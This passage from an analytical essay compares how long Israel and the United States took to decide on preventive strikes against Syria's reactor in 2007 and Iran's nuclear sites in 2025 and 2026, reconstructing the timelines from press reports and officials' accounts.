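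The missing facilities do not fully explain why Bush decided against a strike. Arms Control Wonk finds it puzzling that anyone took comfort from the CIA's failure to find them, since Syria might have hidden them and the reactor could have started while the Americans waited. Abrams and colleagues say the officials mostly agreed about the facts and argued about policy. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and was still fighting there and in Afghanistan. *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars of Choice* quotes Gates as writing that people would see a strike as "another rash act by a trigger-happy administration". Zenko thinks the risk of attacking another Muslim country mattered more to Bush than the gaps in the intelligence.

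Hayden may have influenced the outcome too. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, reported that Hayden later told people he had shaped his briefing to discourage a strike. Abrams and colleagues call Woodward's account misleading and say Hayden made clear he thought the reactor was for weapons. These claims are compatible, since Hayden could have held that belief and still stressed how little he could prove.

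The two governments also disagreed about how Syria would respond to a strike. CIA analysts expected its president, Bashar al-Assad, to go to war if anyone bombed the reactor. Dagan thought Assad would do nothing as long as Israel kept quiet, because retaliating would mean admitting that he had broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hayden later conceded that Dagan had been right. Israel also had more to gain from a strike than the United States did, since Olmert saw the reactor as a threat to Israel's existence.

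Bush could also refuse to bomb the reactor without leaving it standing. Hayden said he was fairly comfortable that Israel would attack if the United States did not, and Abrams wondered whether Bush wanted Israel to do it. Bush's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than refusals by leaders who had no ally ready to strike.

### The quarrel between Olmert and Barak

An Israeli prime minister needs the security cabinet's approval to order an attack like this. The armed forces told ministers in early June that they were ready. Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, then took over the defence ministry, and by July the cabinet's members were divided over timing.

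Barak (2022), in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, writes that on his first day he found the planners hoping to strike within a week or two. He rejected their plan for a large air attack, which would certainly destroy the reactor but might start a war with Syria and with Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon. He also rejected a more discreet operation because it might leave the reactor standing. He asked for a plan that would destroy the reactor with little risk of war. About a week later the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, outlined a smaller air raid that he said would take a little over a month to prepare. Yadlin proposed another operation that needed about two months. The air force kept the large attack ready in case of a leak.

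Barak also had the army prepare for a wider war. In August an American ship delivered 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts that he had requested from Washington.

Olmert and most of the security chiefs thought Barak was taking too great a risk with the reactor's start-up date. At the cabinet meeting of 1 August, a general began to read out the armed forces' recommendation to attack as soon as possible, and Barak ordered him to stop. Olmert took the general's notes and read them aloud. Barak defends his order by saying that officers may not bring recommendations to the cabinet that their minister has not seen. On 3 August he told the forces to have the new plans ready by 1 September. He says that he and Olmert settled most of their differences by letter around the middle of August.

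Olmert suspected that Barak had a political motive for wanting to wait. An official inquiry into Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon was due to report around the end of the year, and it might have forced Olmert to resign. Barak could then have ordered the strike and taken the credit. Yadlin shared the suspicion, Shkedi doubted it, and Barak calls it "complete nonsense". The timetable mostly supports Barak, because the plans he commissioned in June were due to be ready by about the end of August, well before the inquiry was expected to finish. His colleagues became suspicious because he argued that Israel could still bomb the reactor after it had started operating. Barak says he was only trying to calm them down.

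Israel used Shkedi's plan for a smaller raid, which had not existed when Barak took office. Syria did not retaliate, but nobody can know whether it would have retaliated against the larger attack. Barak's intervention delayed the strike by 11 weeks at most. Olmert was still waiting for Bush's answer during the first three and a half of those weeks, so Barak alone probably caused a shorter delay.

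### The vote and the clocks

Around 1 September Olmert and Barak agreed to convene the cabinet on 5 September. The day before the meeting, Israel's embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The chief of staff told ministers that the aircraft had to go that night. Abrams attributes the timing of the strike to fear of a leak. But Barak says that he and Olmert already intended to give the order straight after the vote, in which case the journalist's questions had little effect on the timing.

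The ministers met at about noon and finished by early evening. All voted for the strike except Avi Dichter, the internal security minister, who abstained because he wanted the full cabinet to choose the timing. His colleagues left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, and the three gave the final order as soon as the others had gone. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the aircraft took off at 10.30 that night and struck about two hours later.

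| Clock | Start | Syria, 2007 | Osirak, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence to strike | Israel notices the building, summer 2006 | 12 to 15 months | About 6½ years |
| Confirmation to strike | Olmert's briefing, 8 March 2007 | 182 days | About 26 months |
| Approval in principle to strike | Cabinet vote, 5 September | Less than a day | 31 to 34 weeks |
| Final order to strike | Decision by three ministers that evening | 6 to 8 hours | 2 days |

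The third clock is so short because the cabinet voted only after the argument was over and the forces were ready. Wertman cites a view that the real turning point was the meeting of 8 August, and counting from then would give 29 days.

The American government took 86 days to decide, from Gates's briefing on 18 April to Bush's call on 13 July. Hayden presented his findings at a meeting on the 60th day.

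Israel could have struck in about half the time it took. In early June, roughly three months after Olmert saw the photographs, its forces reported that they were ready. Israel spent the other three months waiting for Bush, preparing a less provocative raid, getting ready for war and winning over the cabinet, much of it at the same time. It might have been able to strike even sooner than June. Shkedi told Barak that he had designed the large attack to be launched at the shortest possible notice, and that if the secret had begun to leak, his aircraft would probably have attacked before they were fully prepared.

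## Israel's decision to attack Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran at 2.55 a.m. on 13 June 2025. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had ordered preparations by November 2024. He and his defence minister reportedly fixed the date on 9 June, and the security cabinet voted on the evening of 12 June. The attack opened a twelve-day war against nuclear sites, missile forces, air defences, scientists and generals. It needed far more preparation than Israel's earlier attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, each of which was destroyed in a single raid.

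Many of the dates come from Israeli officials who spoke anonymously during or just after the war. They had reason to present the attack as well planned and unavoidable.

### Why Israel had held back

Netanyahu had warned about Iran's nuclear programme for more than 30 years. Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* attributes Israel's restraint to American opposition and to the threat of retaliation from enemies on its borders, including Hezbollah in Lebanon. The military also had doubts, because it expected a strike to delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and to start a difficult war with Hezbollah, according to Ilnai (2025), in *The untold story of the Iran war*.

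Most of these obstacles shrank in the last months of 2024. In September Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and badly weakened the group. Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, its second direct attack that year. Israel responded on 26 October by bombing Iranian air defences and missile factories. The Jerusalem Post reports that after this raid Israel knew it could destroy Iran's nuclear facilities "nearly at will". Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November, and in December the Syrian government fell, which opened the airspace on the way to Iran.

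Netanyahu still waited. Hezbollah fired rockets at northern Israel hundreds of times a day until a ceasefire on 27 November, and Israel wanted a hostage deal with Hamas, which took effect on 19 January. The newspaper also reports that Israeli leaders were almost sure Trump would accept an attack around the middle of 2025, so they saw no need to hurry.

### From an order to a plan

On the day of the attack, Netanyahu said publicly that he had issued the directive in November 2024, shortly after Nasrallah's death (Ynet's *Netanyahu*). But Nasrallah died in late September, which would fit October better. Anonymous officials cited in Axios' *Israel's strike on Iran was 8 months in the making* (2025) and in Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* also point to October. According to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald, Israel began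 its preparations in December. The dates may differ because the accounts describe different steps, such as the directive, the first staff work and the first visible preparations.

Israel had contingency plans for striking Iran's nuclear sites long before the June 2025 attack, and by mid-2023 its intelligence staff had identified hundreds of possible targets. The new plan still took about six months, because it covered Iran's missiles and military command as well as the nuclear programme. An article in The Jerusalem Post describes the planning month by month. In late November 2024, intelligence officers and the air force held a ten-hour conference, and about 120 people then worked on the problem. In January the planners thought they might have to tell the government that they could not achieve a quick victory. They found a different approach in February or March, and the plans were ready by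 April.

The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* dates the first finished plans for an air campaign to January. Those plans may have been less ambitious than the version the planners completed in April.

Israel's decision to attack became firm between December 2024 and March 2025. Ilnai writes that by December Israel's leaders were arguing only about when to strike. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, also says they decided in late 2024 to attack by the middle of 2025. But a decision taken in December must have been conditional, since planners did not yet know whether they could carry it out. Two people told Shih and colleagues that senior officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States. There is no known cabinet vote on this decision, whereas in 1980 Begin's ministers voted on a raid months before it took place.

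### The dates that passed

Netanyahu has said he first planned the attack for late April, but various circumstances prevented it. Ynet's headline attributes the delay to operational reasons. American officials gave a different explanation. JTA's *Trump scuttled Israeli attack on Iran’s nuclear facilities* summarises a New York Times report that Israel had a plan to attack in May, but Trump told Netanyahu at the White House in April that the United States would not support it. Trump then announced direct talks with Iran.

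Both explanations could be true. The plans were ready only in April, so an attack that month would have left little margin. But Netanyahu was speaking on the first day of a war in which he wanted American help, so he had good reason not to blame Trump for a delay.

An earlier proposal would have taken even longer. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the proposal combined bombing with a commando raid on underground sites, and that the military could not have the commandos ready before October 2025. Netanyahu wanted to move sooner, so the planners turned to a plan that used only bombing and relied more on American support.

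Trump kept asking Israel for more time to negotiate. On 28 May he said he had told Netanyahu that an attack would be "inappropriate to do right now" because a deal was very close (Gambrell, Miller and Madhani (2025)). On 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal, which would eventually have required Iran to stop enriching uranium. Another round of talks was due on 15 June.

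Reports of a quarrel between the two governments are less reliable from late May onwards, because Netanyahu's office was by then feeding journalists false stories to make Iran feel safe. His aides said that Trump had tried to restrain him in a telephone call on 9 June. Israeli officials later told Axios that the call was about coordinating the attack, and one claimed "a clear U.S. green light". The New York Times investigation found that Netanyahu told Trump the attack would go ahead and that Trump made no commitment. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said after the war that Israel had no explicit American commitment and took silence as consent, according to Israel National News. His version is more credible because he gave it under his own name and it claims less American support. The report of Trump's refusal in April is also more reliable than the later stories, because it came from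 American officials more than a month before the deception began.

### The last two weeks

Netanyahu said in a television interview during the war that he had settled the exact timing only two weeks earlier, which means early June. Katz said that the military reached full readiness on 9 June (Ynet's *Inside 'Plan Tornado'*). An anonymous defence official told Israel National News that Netanyahu and Katz signed an alert order the same day and chose the date of the attack. Israel Hayom's *The perfect deception* (2025) also reports an order signed that day.

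Netanyahu told at least one outsider about the planned attack before most of his ministers had voted on it. Israel National News cites a later New York Times report that he told Moshe Gafni, an ultra-Orthodox member of parliament with no security clearance, on 9 June, when ultra-Orthodox parties were threatening to bring down the government.

The security cabinet met at about 8 p.m. on 12 June, officially to discuss hostage negotiations, according to All Israel News' *How did Israel manage to keep the opening strike secret*. Ministers signed secrecy forms and gave up their phones, and they could not leave until the explosions began in Iran. Officials told them that only the United States could destroy Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, according to leaked transcripts summarised in The Yeshiva World's *May God Help Us*. They approved the attack anyway, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir,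 later recalled that they voted by a show of hands (Israel National News). By the time he and the other commanders had driven from Jerusalem to their headquarters, the pilots were in the air, where they circled until the final order came.

| Date | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Planning begins | Anonymous officials |
| November 2024 | Netanyahu orders preparations | Netanyahu |
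| December 2024 | Leaders discuss only when to attack | Anonymous officials |
| January 2025 | Israel sets the aim of delaying Iran's nuclear programme | Katz |
| By March 2025 | Leaders decide to strike by June, even alone | Anonymous officials |
| Late April 2025 | First planned date | Netanyahu |
| May 2025 | Planned date that Trump refused to support | Anonymous US officials |
| 9 June 2025 | Military reaches full readiness | Katz |
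| 9 June 2025 | Netanyahu and Katz sign the order and fix the date | Anonymous defence official |
| Night of 12 June 2025 | Cabinet approves the attack | Zamir |
| 13 June 2025, 2.55 a.m. | First strikes | Zamir |

Washington had months of warning. Shih and colleagues report that American intelligence agencies noticed Israel's preparations in late 2024 and predicted a strike in the first half of 2025. By the end of May, the agencies believed an attack was imminent. Iran still seemed surprised, although there were public signs of an attack. Families of American troops began leaving the region on 11 June, and Trump said the next day that an Israeli attack "could very well happen" (ABC Columbia's *11 days in June*).

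### How near the danger was

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the UN Security Council that the threat was imminent and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons (Danon 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Katz told a parliamentary committee that Iran had been planning to strike first, with 400 to 500 missiles (Israel National News). If he was right, the attack was partly pre-emptive. But Shih and colleagues, who interviewed officials and advisers in both countries, found that the main reason for the attack was neither an imminent threat nor new intelligence that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

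Iran's uranium stockpile was the least disputed part of the case for attacking. Iran had greatly increased its stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium since 2018, when Trump withdrew from an international agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2024 Iran announced that it would start thousands more of the centrifuges that enrich uranium (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update, November 24, 2024*). By June, estimates of how many bombs Iran could fuel ranged from nine, the figure Netanyahu gave his ministers, to 15. On 12 June the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was breaking its obligations.

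A bomb also needs a working design and an explosive mechanism, and the evidence about these was much thinner. In the summer of 2024, both countries collected intelligence that Iranian scientists were returning to weapons research that could shorten the last steps. Israeli military intelligence warned about this in writing in January 2025. In May its chief, Shlomi Binder, warned that Iran might be only a few months from a weapon (The Jerusalem Post). American analysts did not conclude that Khamenei had decided to build one, and Israeli officials privately agreed that he had not. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there was never a "smoking gun", although the scientists were studying subjects hard to explain as civilian.

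The two countries' intelligence services therefore disagreed less than their leaders' statements suggested. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, thought the real division was between the analysts and the politicians. As with Syria in 2007, people who accepted mostly the same facts disagreed about how much proof an attack required.

Binder also warned that if Iran could finish a bomb within a few months, Israel might not notice the final effort in time to stop it. This argument did not depend on Khamenei having decided anything. The Jerusalem Post's analysis disputes it, arguing that Israel had penetrated the programme deeply enough to see how far Iran had got, and calls the claim of a point of no return "at least partially spin". The precision of the opening attack gives the newspaper's view some support, since it showed that Israel knew where scientists lived. But Israel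 could have known that without knowing what they had been told to do. After the strikes began, Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the military's Iran desk, said that Israel did not know where the enriched uranium was.

Israel's claims about missiles are harder to reconcile. In October 2024 it said its raid had cut Iran's production from 14 ballistic missiles a week to one, and that recovery would take a year or two. In June 2025 Netanyahu said Iran was aiming for 300 a month, or about 70 a week. Iran may have recovered faster than Israel expected, which would mean that Israel's estimate of the recovery time was badly wrong.

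### Why June

Shih and colleagues conclude that Israel struck when it did because it saw a rare opportunity. Its leaders expected Iran to rebuild its air defences in the second half of 2025. According to Axios, Iran was also weeks from opening an underground enrichment site that even the largest American bombs could not reach. Israeli planners also feared that Iran was learning from the raids of 2024. One Israeli official objected that opportunity alone would not have been enough and that Israel acted out of necessity. That may explain why its leaders wanted to attack, but not why they chose June. The Jerusalem Post suggests that the real deadline was October 2025, when a mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire.

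Preparation and diplomacy took up most of the time after October 2024. Preparing the new plan took until April, and Trump's talks then probably caused most of the remaining delay. The BESA Center notes that Israel attacked one day after a 60-day period for the talks ran out. Disagreement among ministers, which had once postponed the raid on Osirak, is not known to have delayed this attack.

| Clock | Start | Length |
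|---|---|---|
| First evidence to strike | Signs of renewed weapons research, summer 2024 | 9 to 12 months |
| Confirmation to strike | Written intelligence warnings, January 2025 | 19 to 23 weeks |
| Approval in principle to strike | Leaders' decision, December 2024 to March 2025 | 2½ to 6½ months |
| Final order to strike | Order to aircraft already in the air, night of 12 June | Less than 7 hours |

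The first clock would run for more than 30 years if it started with Netanyahu's early warnings. The second has no firm starting date because Israel never confirmed that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The fourth leaves out the order of 9 June, which set the date of the attack three to four days in advance.

These times are weak evidence of how quickly Israel could have acted. Israel might have been able to carry out a smaller attack on the nuclear sites soon after 26 October 2024, when Iran's air defences were at their weakest. It used the following months to end its fighting with Hezbollah, prepare a much larger campaign and seek American support. Israel had also fought Iran twice in 2024, so its leaders were deciding whether to widen an existing conflict.

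## The US decision to join the June 2025 strikes

Israel's attack on Iran began at about 8 p.m. on 12 June 2025, Washington time. The first American bombs hit Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, at 6.40 p.m. on 21 June, a little under nine days later. In between, Donald Trump went from refusing to take part to ordering an attack on three nuclear sites, while telling the public he had not made up his mind.

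### Options prepared in advance

The Pentagon had plans to bomb Iran's nuclear sites before Trump returned to office in January 2025. He authorised US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, to develop them further with Israel. By mid-February Central Command's leader, Erik Kurilla, had three main options, according to the NZ Herald. The United States could give Israel fuel and intelligence, the two countries could attack together, or American forces could lead, using stealth bombers and submarine-launched cruise missiles. The attack of 21 June closely resembled the third option.

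When American intelligence agencies concluded in late May that Israel was about to attack, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted Trump to have a range of options so that he could decide quickly. His advisers met several times over the next two weeks and had settled their differences over what to offer him by the time they briefed him at Camp David on 8 June, according to *How Trump quietly made the historic decision to strike Iran* (Liptak, Herb and Holmes 2025). They had therefore resolved some of the disagreements that might have slowed a wartime decision before the war began.

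Trump was still unwilling to join. In a call on 12 June he told Netanyahu that the United States would not stand in Israel's way but that its military would not help with offensive operations, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. That evening Rubio said that the United States had played no role in the attack, although American intelligence agencies were already supporting it.

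### From refusal to approval, 13 to 17 June

Trump's attitude changed overnight. On Friday 13 June he praised the Israeli operation to reporters and told confidants he was leaning towards bombing Fordow. Only the United States had the 30,000-pound "bunker buster" bombs designed for targets as deep underground as Fordow. On Saturday he said much the same to another adviser, who came away convinced that Trump had already decided, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025).

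On the same Saturday, however, an American official told a reporter that the administration was not actively considering joining the war. By Monday the administration had told several Middle Eastern allies that it would stay out unless Iran attacked Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) adds that the administration seemed to expect the allies to pass this on to Tehran, which would give Iran a reason to leave American forces alone. Meanwhile, the US military was preparing to take part, as Axios' *Scoop — Trump's Iran plans* (2025) reported that day.

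Trump also made two attempts at a deal. One was a secret proposal, dated 15 June and sent through Qatar, to lift all sanctions on Iran if it stopped supporting Hezbollah and Hamas and replaced Fordow and its other working plants with facilities that could not enrich uranium. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) first disclosed these terms. It cites a senior diplomat who said that Iran rejected the offer and Trump then authorised the strikes.

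In the second attempt, Trump and Turkey's president tried to arrange a meeting in Istanbul. Vance and Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had started packing when the plan collapsed on Monday afternoon. Axios' *It was a headfake* reports that it collapsed because Khamenei was in hiding and nobody could reach him to get his approval for the talks. Israeli bombing also made it too dangerous for Iranian officials to travel. The war had left Iran's leaders only a few days to answer and made it harder for them to do so.

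Before leaving a summit in Canada early, on Monday night, Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin final planning for a strike. On Tuesday 17 June he met his national security team in the White House Situation Room and asked about the plans, the risks and the reliability of the bombs, which no air force had ever used in combat. The military told him it was sure they would work. He approved the attack plans that day but withheld the final order, to see whether Iran would give up enrichment.

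### From approval to the bombing, 18 to 21 June

The approval leaked within a day, and the Wall Street Journal reported it on Wednesday. Reuters relayed the story in *Trump privately approved attack plans for Iran pending final order, WSJ reports* (Ward and Acharya, 2025). The leak infuriated Trump, who was telling reporters, "I may do it, I may not do it."

On Thursday 19 June, President Trump said in a statement read out by the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, that there was a substantial chance of negotiations and that he would decide "within the next two weeks" whether to attack Iran. By then the US military had moved refuelling tankers and fighters into position.

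European leaders met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva on Friday. Afterwards, American officials thought Iran would not talk to them unless Trump asked Israel to stop its attacks, which he was unwilling to do. At about 5 p.m. he ordered the mission to begin.

The B-2 stealth bombers left Missouri at midnight, according to the Pentagon briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Seven flew east towards Iran, and others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. One guest at the golf club recalled the bombers being in the air while Trump socialised on Friday evening, but midnight is more likely because an 18-hour flight starting then matches the time of the bombing.

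Trump gave the final order on Saturday afternoon. A White House official confirmed the day to the news agency AFP (Kemp 2025, *Bluff and last-minute orders*). A submarine launched more than two dozen cruise missiles at about 5 p.m., and Trump reached the White House an hour later. The bombers and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan between 6.40 and 7.05 p.m.

### How the bombers left before the final order

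The flight was so long that Trump could send the bombers off without committing himself to the attack. On Saturday afternoon his staff told him that the bombers were about to reach the point of no return, and he told them to proceed. An adviser told Axios, "Once the B-2s were radio silent, it was too late."

Sending the bombers off before Saturday's order saved most of a day. If they had waited on the ground, they could not have reached Iran before Sunday morning in Washington, which was afternoon in Iran. They would have had to strike in daylight or wait for the next night.

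In June 2019 Trump approved strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, then cancelled them at the last minute. According to Fortune (2019), he later said that if the planes had taken off, they would soon have reached "a point where you wouldn't turn back or couldn't turn back". In 2025 the planes could still have turned back until many hours after take-off.

Vance dated the final decision later still, telling NBC News' *Meet the Press* (2025) that it came minutes before the bombs fell and that Trump could have called off the attack until the last minute. This is hard to reconcile with the adviser's account of radio silence. Even if a recall was still possible, the attack had already begun, because the submarine had launched its missiles more than an hour and a half before the first bombs fell. Vance may have been describing the president's authority to stop the attack, which few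 people in the administration believed Trump would use.

### Conflicting dates for the decision

Published accounts differ on when Trump decided to attack, with dates on almost every day from 14 to 21 June. Freiberg (2025), in *When Trump joined the war*, cites an unsourced report by Israel's Channel 12 that Trump made the decision on Wednesday 18 June. Most of the accounts correctly date one step towards the attack.

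| Date of "the decision" | Account | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | An adviser's impression, in The New York Times | Said he was leaning towards bombing Fordow |
| 17 June | To Vima | Approved the plans but withheld the final order |
| 18 June | Channel 12, cited by Freiberg | Probably the same approval, as Israel learned of it |
| 19 June | Axios | Concluded that force was necessary |
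| 20 June, about 5 p.m. | The New York Times | Ordered the mission to begin |
| 21 June, afternoon | Kemp | Gave the final order |
| 21 June, minutes before the bombing | Vance, on NBC News | Let the attack continue |

Tuesday 17 June is the best date for Trump's approval in principle. Channel 12's date may refer to the same event, because Trump told his aides late on Tuesday, and Wednesday begins in Israel at 5 p.m. Washington time. The Thursday date is probably when he gave up on the condition he had attached to his approval. An Israeli official said that by the time of the "two weeks" statement Trump had authorised military action and knew exactly when it would happen. If so, at some point between Tuesday and Thursday he chose the date of the attack.

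| Clock | Start | United States, June 2025 | Israel, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence to strike | CIA reports of research into a faster route to a bomb, 2023 | 1½ to 2½ years | 9 to 12 months |
| Confirmation to strike | Officials conclude that Iran is stalling, mid-May 2025 | About 5 weeks | 19 to 23 weeks |
| Approval in principle to strike | Trump approves the plans, 17 June | 4 days | 2½ to 6½ months |
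| Final order to strike | Trump's order on the afternoon of 21 June | Less than 7 hours | Less than 7 hours |

The confirmation clock is the least certain. According to Vance, the president's whole senior team thought by mid-May that Iran was no longer negotiating seriously, but that judgement was about the talks, not about whether Iran was building a bomb. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said he was told at a briefing on 16 June that nothing had changed. Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony, and the United States, like Israel, struck without confirming that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

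The length of the fourth clock depends on which order counts as final. It would run for almost 26 hours if it started with Friday's order to begin the mission. Saturday's order is the better starting point because officials describe it as a separate instruction, without which the bombers would not have gone in.

The nine days people usually quote start with Israel's first strikes and do not match any of the four clocks. Those strikes changed what an American attack would involve, but by then the United States had long been studying the danger and preparing its options.

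### Deception and real indecision

The New York Times calls the "two weeks" statement "almost entirely a deception". Trump dictated it before lunch with Steve Bannon, a former aide who opposed joining the war, and some opponents of a strike took the lunch as a sign that he was hesitating. The westbound bombers were also a deception. They flew with their transponders on so that flight trackers would follow them, while the bombers heading for Iran had theirs off.

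Trump's uncertainty earlier in the week was probably real. A senior official described a "real debate" that changed on Tuesday, when Trump signalled that he was leaning towards an attack. The US approaches to Iran also suggest that he had not made up his mind, although their terms were so demanding that he may have expected a refusal. Axios' *Trump team proposes Iran talks this week on nuclear deal, ceasefire* (2025) reports that on 17 June an official described the decision about the bunker busters as leverage over Iran. Military deployments could support either a threat or an attack, so Trump could prepare for days without choosing, and observers could not tell which he intended.

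The official denial of 14 June and the assurances to allies may have been lies, or officials may have been honestly describing a policy that the president was abandoning in private conversations.

Trump's aides also had reason to portray his hesitation as cunning once the attack had succeeded. Axios notes that they worked hard to give an impression of total command. Before the attack, military planners worried that Trump's threatening posts were warning Iran, and one official called him the "biggest threat to opsec" (operational security). The two-week statement and the decoy flight helped repair the damage to secrecy, which Trump had partly caused.

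Genuine opposition to the war made the deception more believable. Doran suggests in *Ultimate Deception* that analysts in Tehran were probably listening to Trump supporters such as the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who campaigned against attacking Iran and seemed close to the president's circle. Channel 12 suggested that reports of Vance's doubts might also have been part of the deception, though the doubts may have been real. Before the war, Vance feared a long conflict to overthrow Iran's government but was open to a limited Israeli strike, and he could have held the same views about a one-night American attack.

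### Who advised Trump and who was left out

Trump met his national security advisers every day in the week before the strike. A Washington Post report summarised in Mediaite's *Tulsi Gabbard AND Pete Hegseth Are Both Being Cut Out of Key* decisions listed his "tier one" advisers as Vance, Rubio, the CIA director John Ratcliffe and Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Gabbard and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were outside this group. A Pentagon spokesman called the claim about Hegseth "completely false", according to Raw Story's *'Momentous': High-profile Trump Cabinet members benched as Iran decision looms*. Hegseth received Trump's orders on both Friday and Saturday, but he could have passed them on without having much say in the decision.

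NBC reported a wider circle that included Witkoff, Kurilla and two senior White House aides, according to Latin Times' *Marco Rubio Reportedly Part Of Trump's Inner Circle*. NBC said Trump was also "crowdsourcing" advice from allies outside the government.

Gabbard's absence probably mattered more than Hegseth's, because her job was to present the intelligence agencies' collective judgement, which did not support the claim that Iran was building a bomb. She had also missed the Camp David meeting because of National Guard duty. Ratcliffe attended, but he delivered intelligence without arguing for either side. The agencies' doubts may therefore have had no strong advocate present.

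Two outside reviews tested the CIA's evidence on Syria's reactor in 2007. No similar review is known to have taken place in June 2025. Outside review was less necessary in one respect, because nobody doubted that Fordow was an enrichment plant. The uncertainty was about what Iran's leaders intended, and re-examining the site could not have resolved that.

Treverton (2026), in *How the National Security Council typically functions to plan and fully assess risks*, writes that a committee of deputies from the main security departments normally reviews plans and options before they reach the president. Treverton, a former official, adds that the administration halved the council's staff to about 150 in May 2025. His criticism is mainly about the later 2026 war. In 2025 senior advisers did compare options before the Camp David meeting, so it is more accurate to say that the administration shortened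 this review and did it early than that it skipped it.

Trump worried mainly about whether the bombs would destroy the sites and whether the attack would draw the United States into a long war. Officials were confident that the bombs would destroy the sites, but they could not promise him that Iran's retaliation would stay limited. He went ahead anyway. While the strike was under way, Witkoff messaged Iran's foreign minister that it was a single operation.

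Few people outside the administration knew of the plan. Channel 12 reported that five Israeli ministers, including Netanyahu, learned of it and that the rest of Israel's security cabinet did not. The United States told some Gulf governments that it was ready to strike within days, but did not name targets or a time. Leading Republicans in Congress heard something beforehand, leading Democrats did not, and Trump did not ask Congress for a vote. Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* sums up the resulting system as "One person decides". Leaving the decision to one person removed the step of getting others to agree, which had taken Israel's governments weeks or months in 1980 and 2007.

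### Two readings of the nine days

The first reading is that a superpower can decide on a preventive strike in about nine days. On 12 June Trump refused to let American forces join the attack, and on 21 June they bombed Iran. He ordered final planning to begin only five days before the strike. Caine told reporters, "In just a matter of weeks, this went from strategic planning to global execution."

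But at the same briefing Hegseth said that the plan had taken "months and weeks of positioning and preparation". The planners who refined it in June worked from plans the military had drawn up years earlier. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) reports that four days after the briefing, Caine traced the study of Fordow, and the development of a bomb to destroy it, back more than 15 years.

The second reading is that Trump took only the last step in a long process, after Israel had removed much of the risk. Israeli aircraft had been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week. In the 48 hours before the US strikes, they destroyed several more systems at the administration's request, according to Axios' *At Trump's request, Israel cleared way for U.S. bombers in Iran* (2025). Caine said only that American forces had taken advantage of Israel's preparatory work on the approach route.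 He knew of no shots fired at the bombers on the way in or out.

CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* (2025) argues that the opportunity created by Iran's weakened defences might not have lasted, and Vance said the attack might not have been possible six months later.

Trump could also see how the Israeli campaign went before deciding whether to join. Iran International's *Israel was planning regime change in Iran when Trump declared truce* (2025) summarises a report by the columnist David Ignatius that the United States had signalled it would join only if the campaign was going well. If so, Trump's refusal on 12 June may have been less firm than it sounded, and he may have spent part of the nine days waiting to see how Israel did. By 16 June Israel claimed control of the sky over Tehran, and Iran had not attacked American forces.

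The second reading explains more of the speed. Without the bombs, the trained crews and the plans, Trump could have changed his mind just as quickly but would have had no attack to order. A president facing undamaged air defences, with no ally already at war, would also have had more risks to consider and debate. But the first reading is right about approval. Trump approved the plans about five days after Israel's first strikes. He had considered helping Israel before then, but there is no good evidence that he had already decided to attack.

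Iran did not force this timetable on Trump. He wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran* (2025) that the aim was to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme, in American interests and in defence of Israel. Vance said it was an open question whether Iran was weeks or months from a weapon. The strike plan was largely in place by Thursday afternoon, so Trump could probably have attacked a day earlier than he did.

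## The 2026 attack on Iran and the strikes called off

The American bombing of June 2025 lasted one night. On 28 February 2026 the United States joined Israel in a much larger attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a war that was still going on six months later. Trump gave the final order less than ten hours before the first strikes, but assembling the forces had taken about a month. During the war he called off several more attacks, one of them about three hours before it was due.

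### From the first request to the build-up

In December 2025, at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida, Netanyahu asked him to approve a new attack on Iran, in which Israel would strike its missile sites in the coming months, according to *All the President’s men*, a New York Times reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues published within days of the attack. California Insider's *How Operation Epic Fury Unfolded* quotes Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that a request from Trump in December prompted the Pentagon to start positioning forces.

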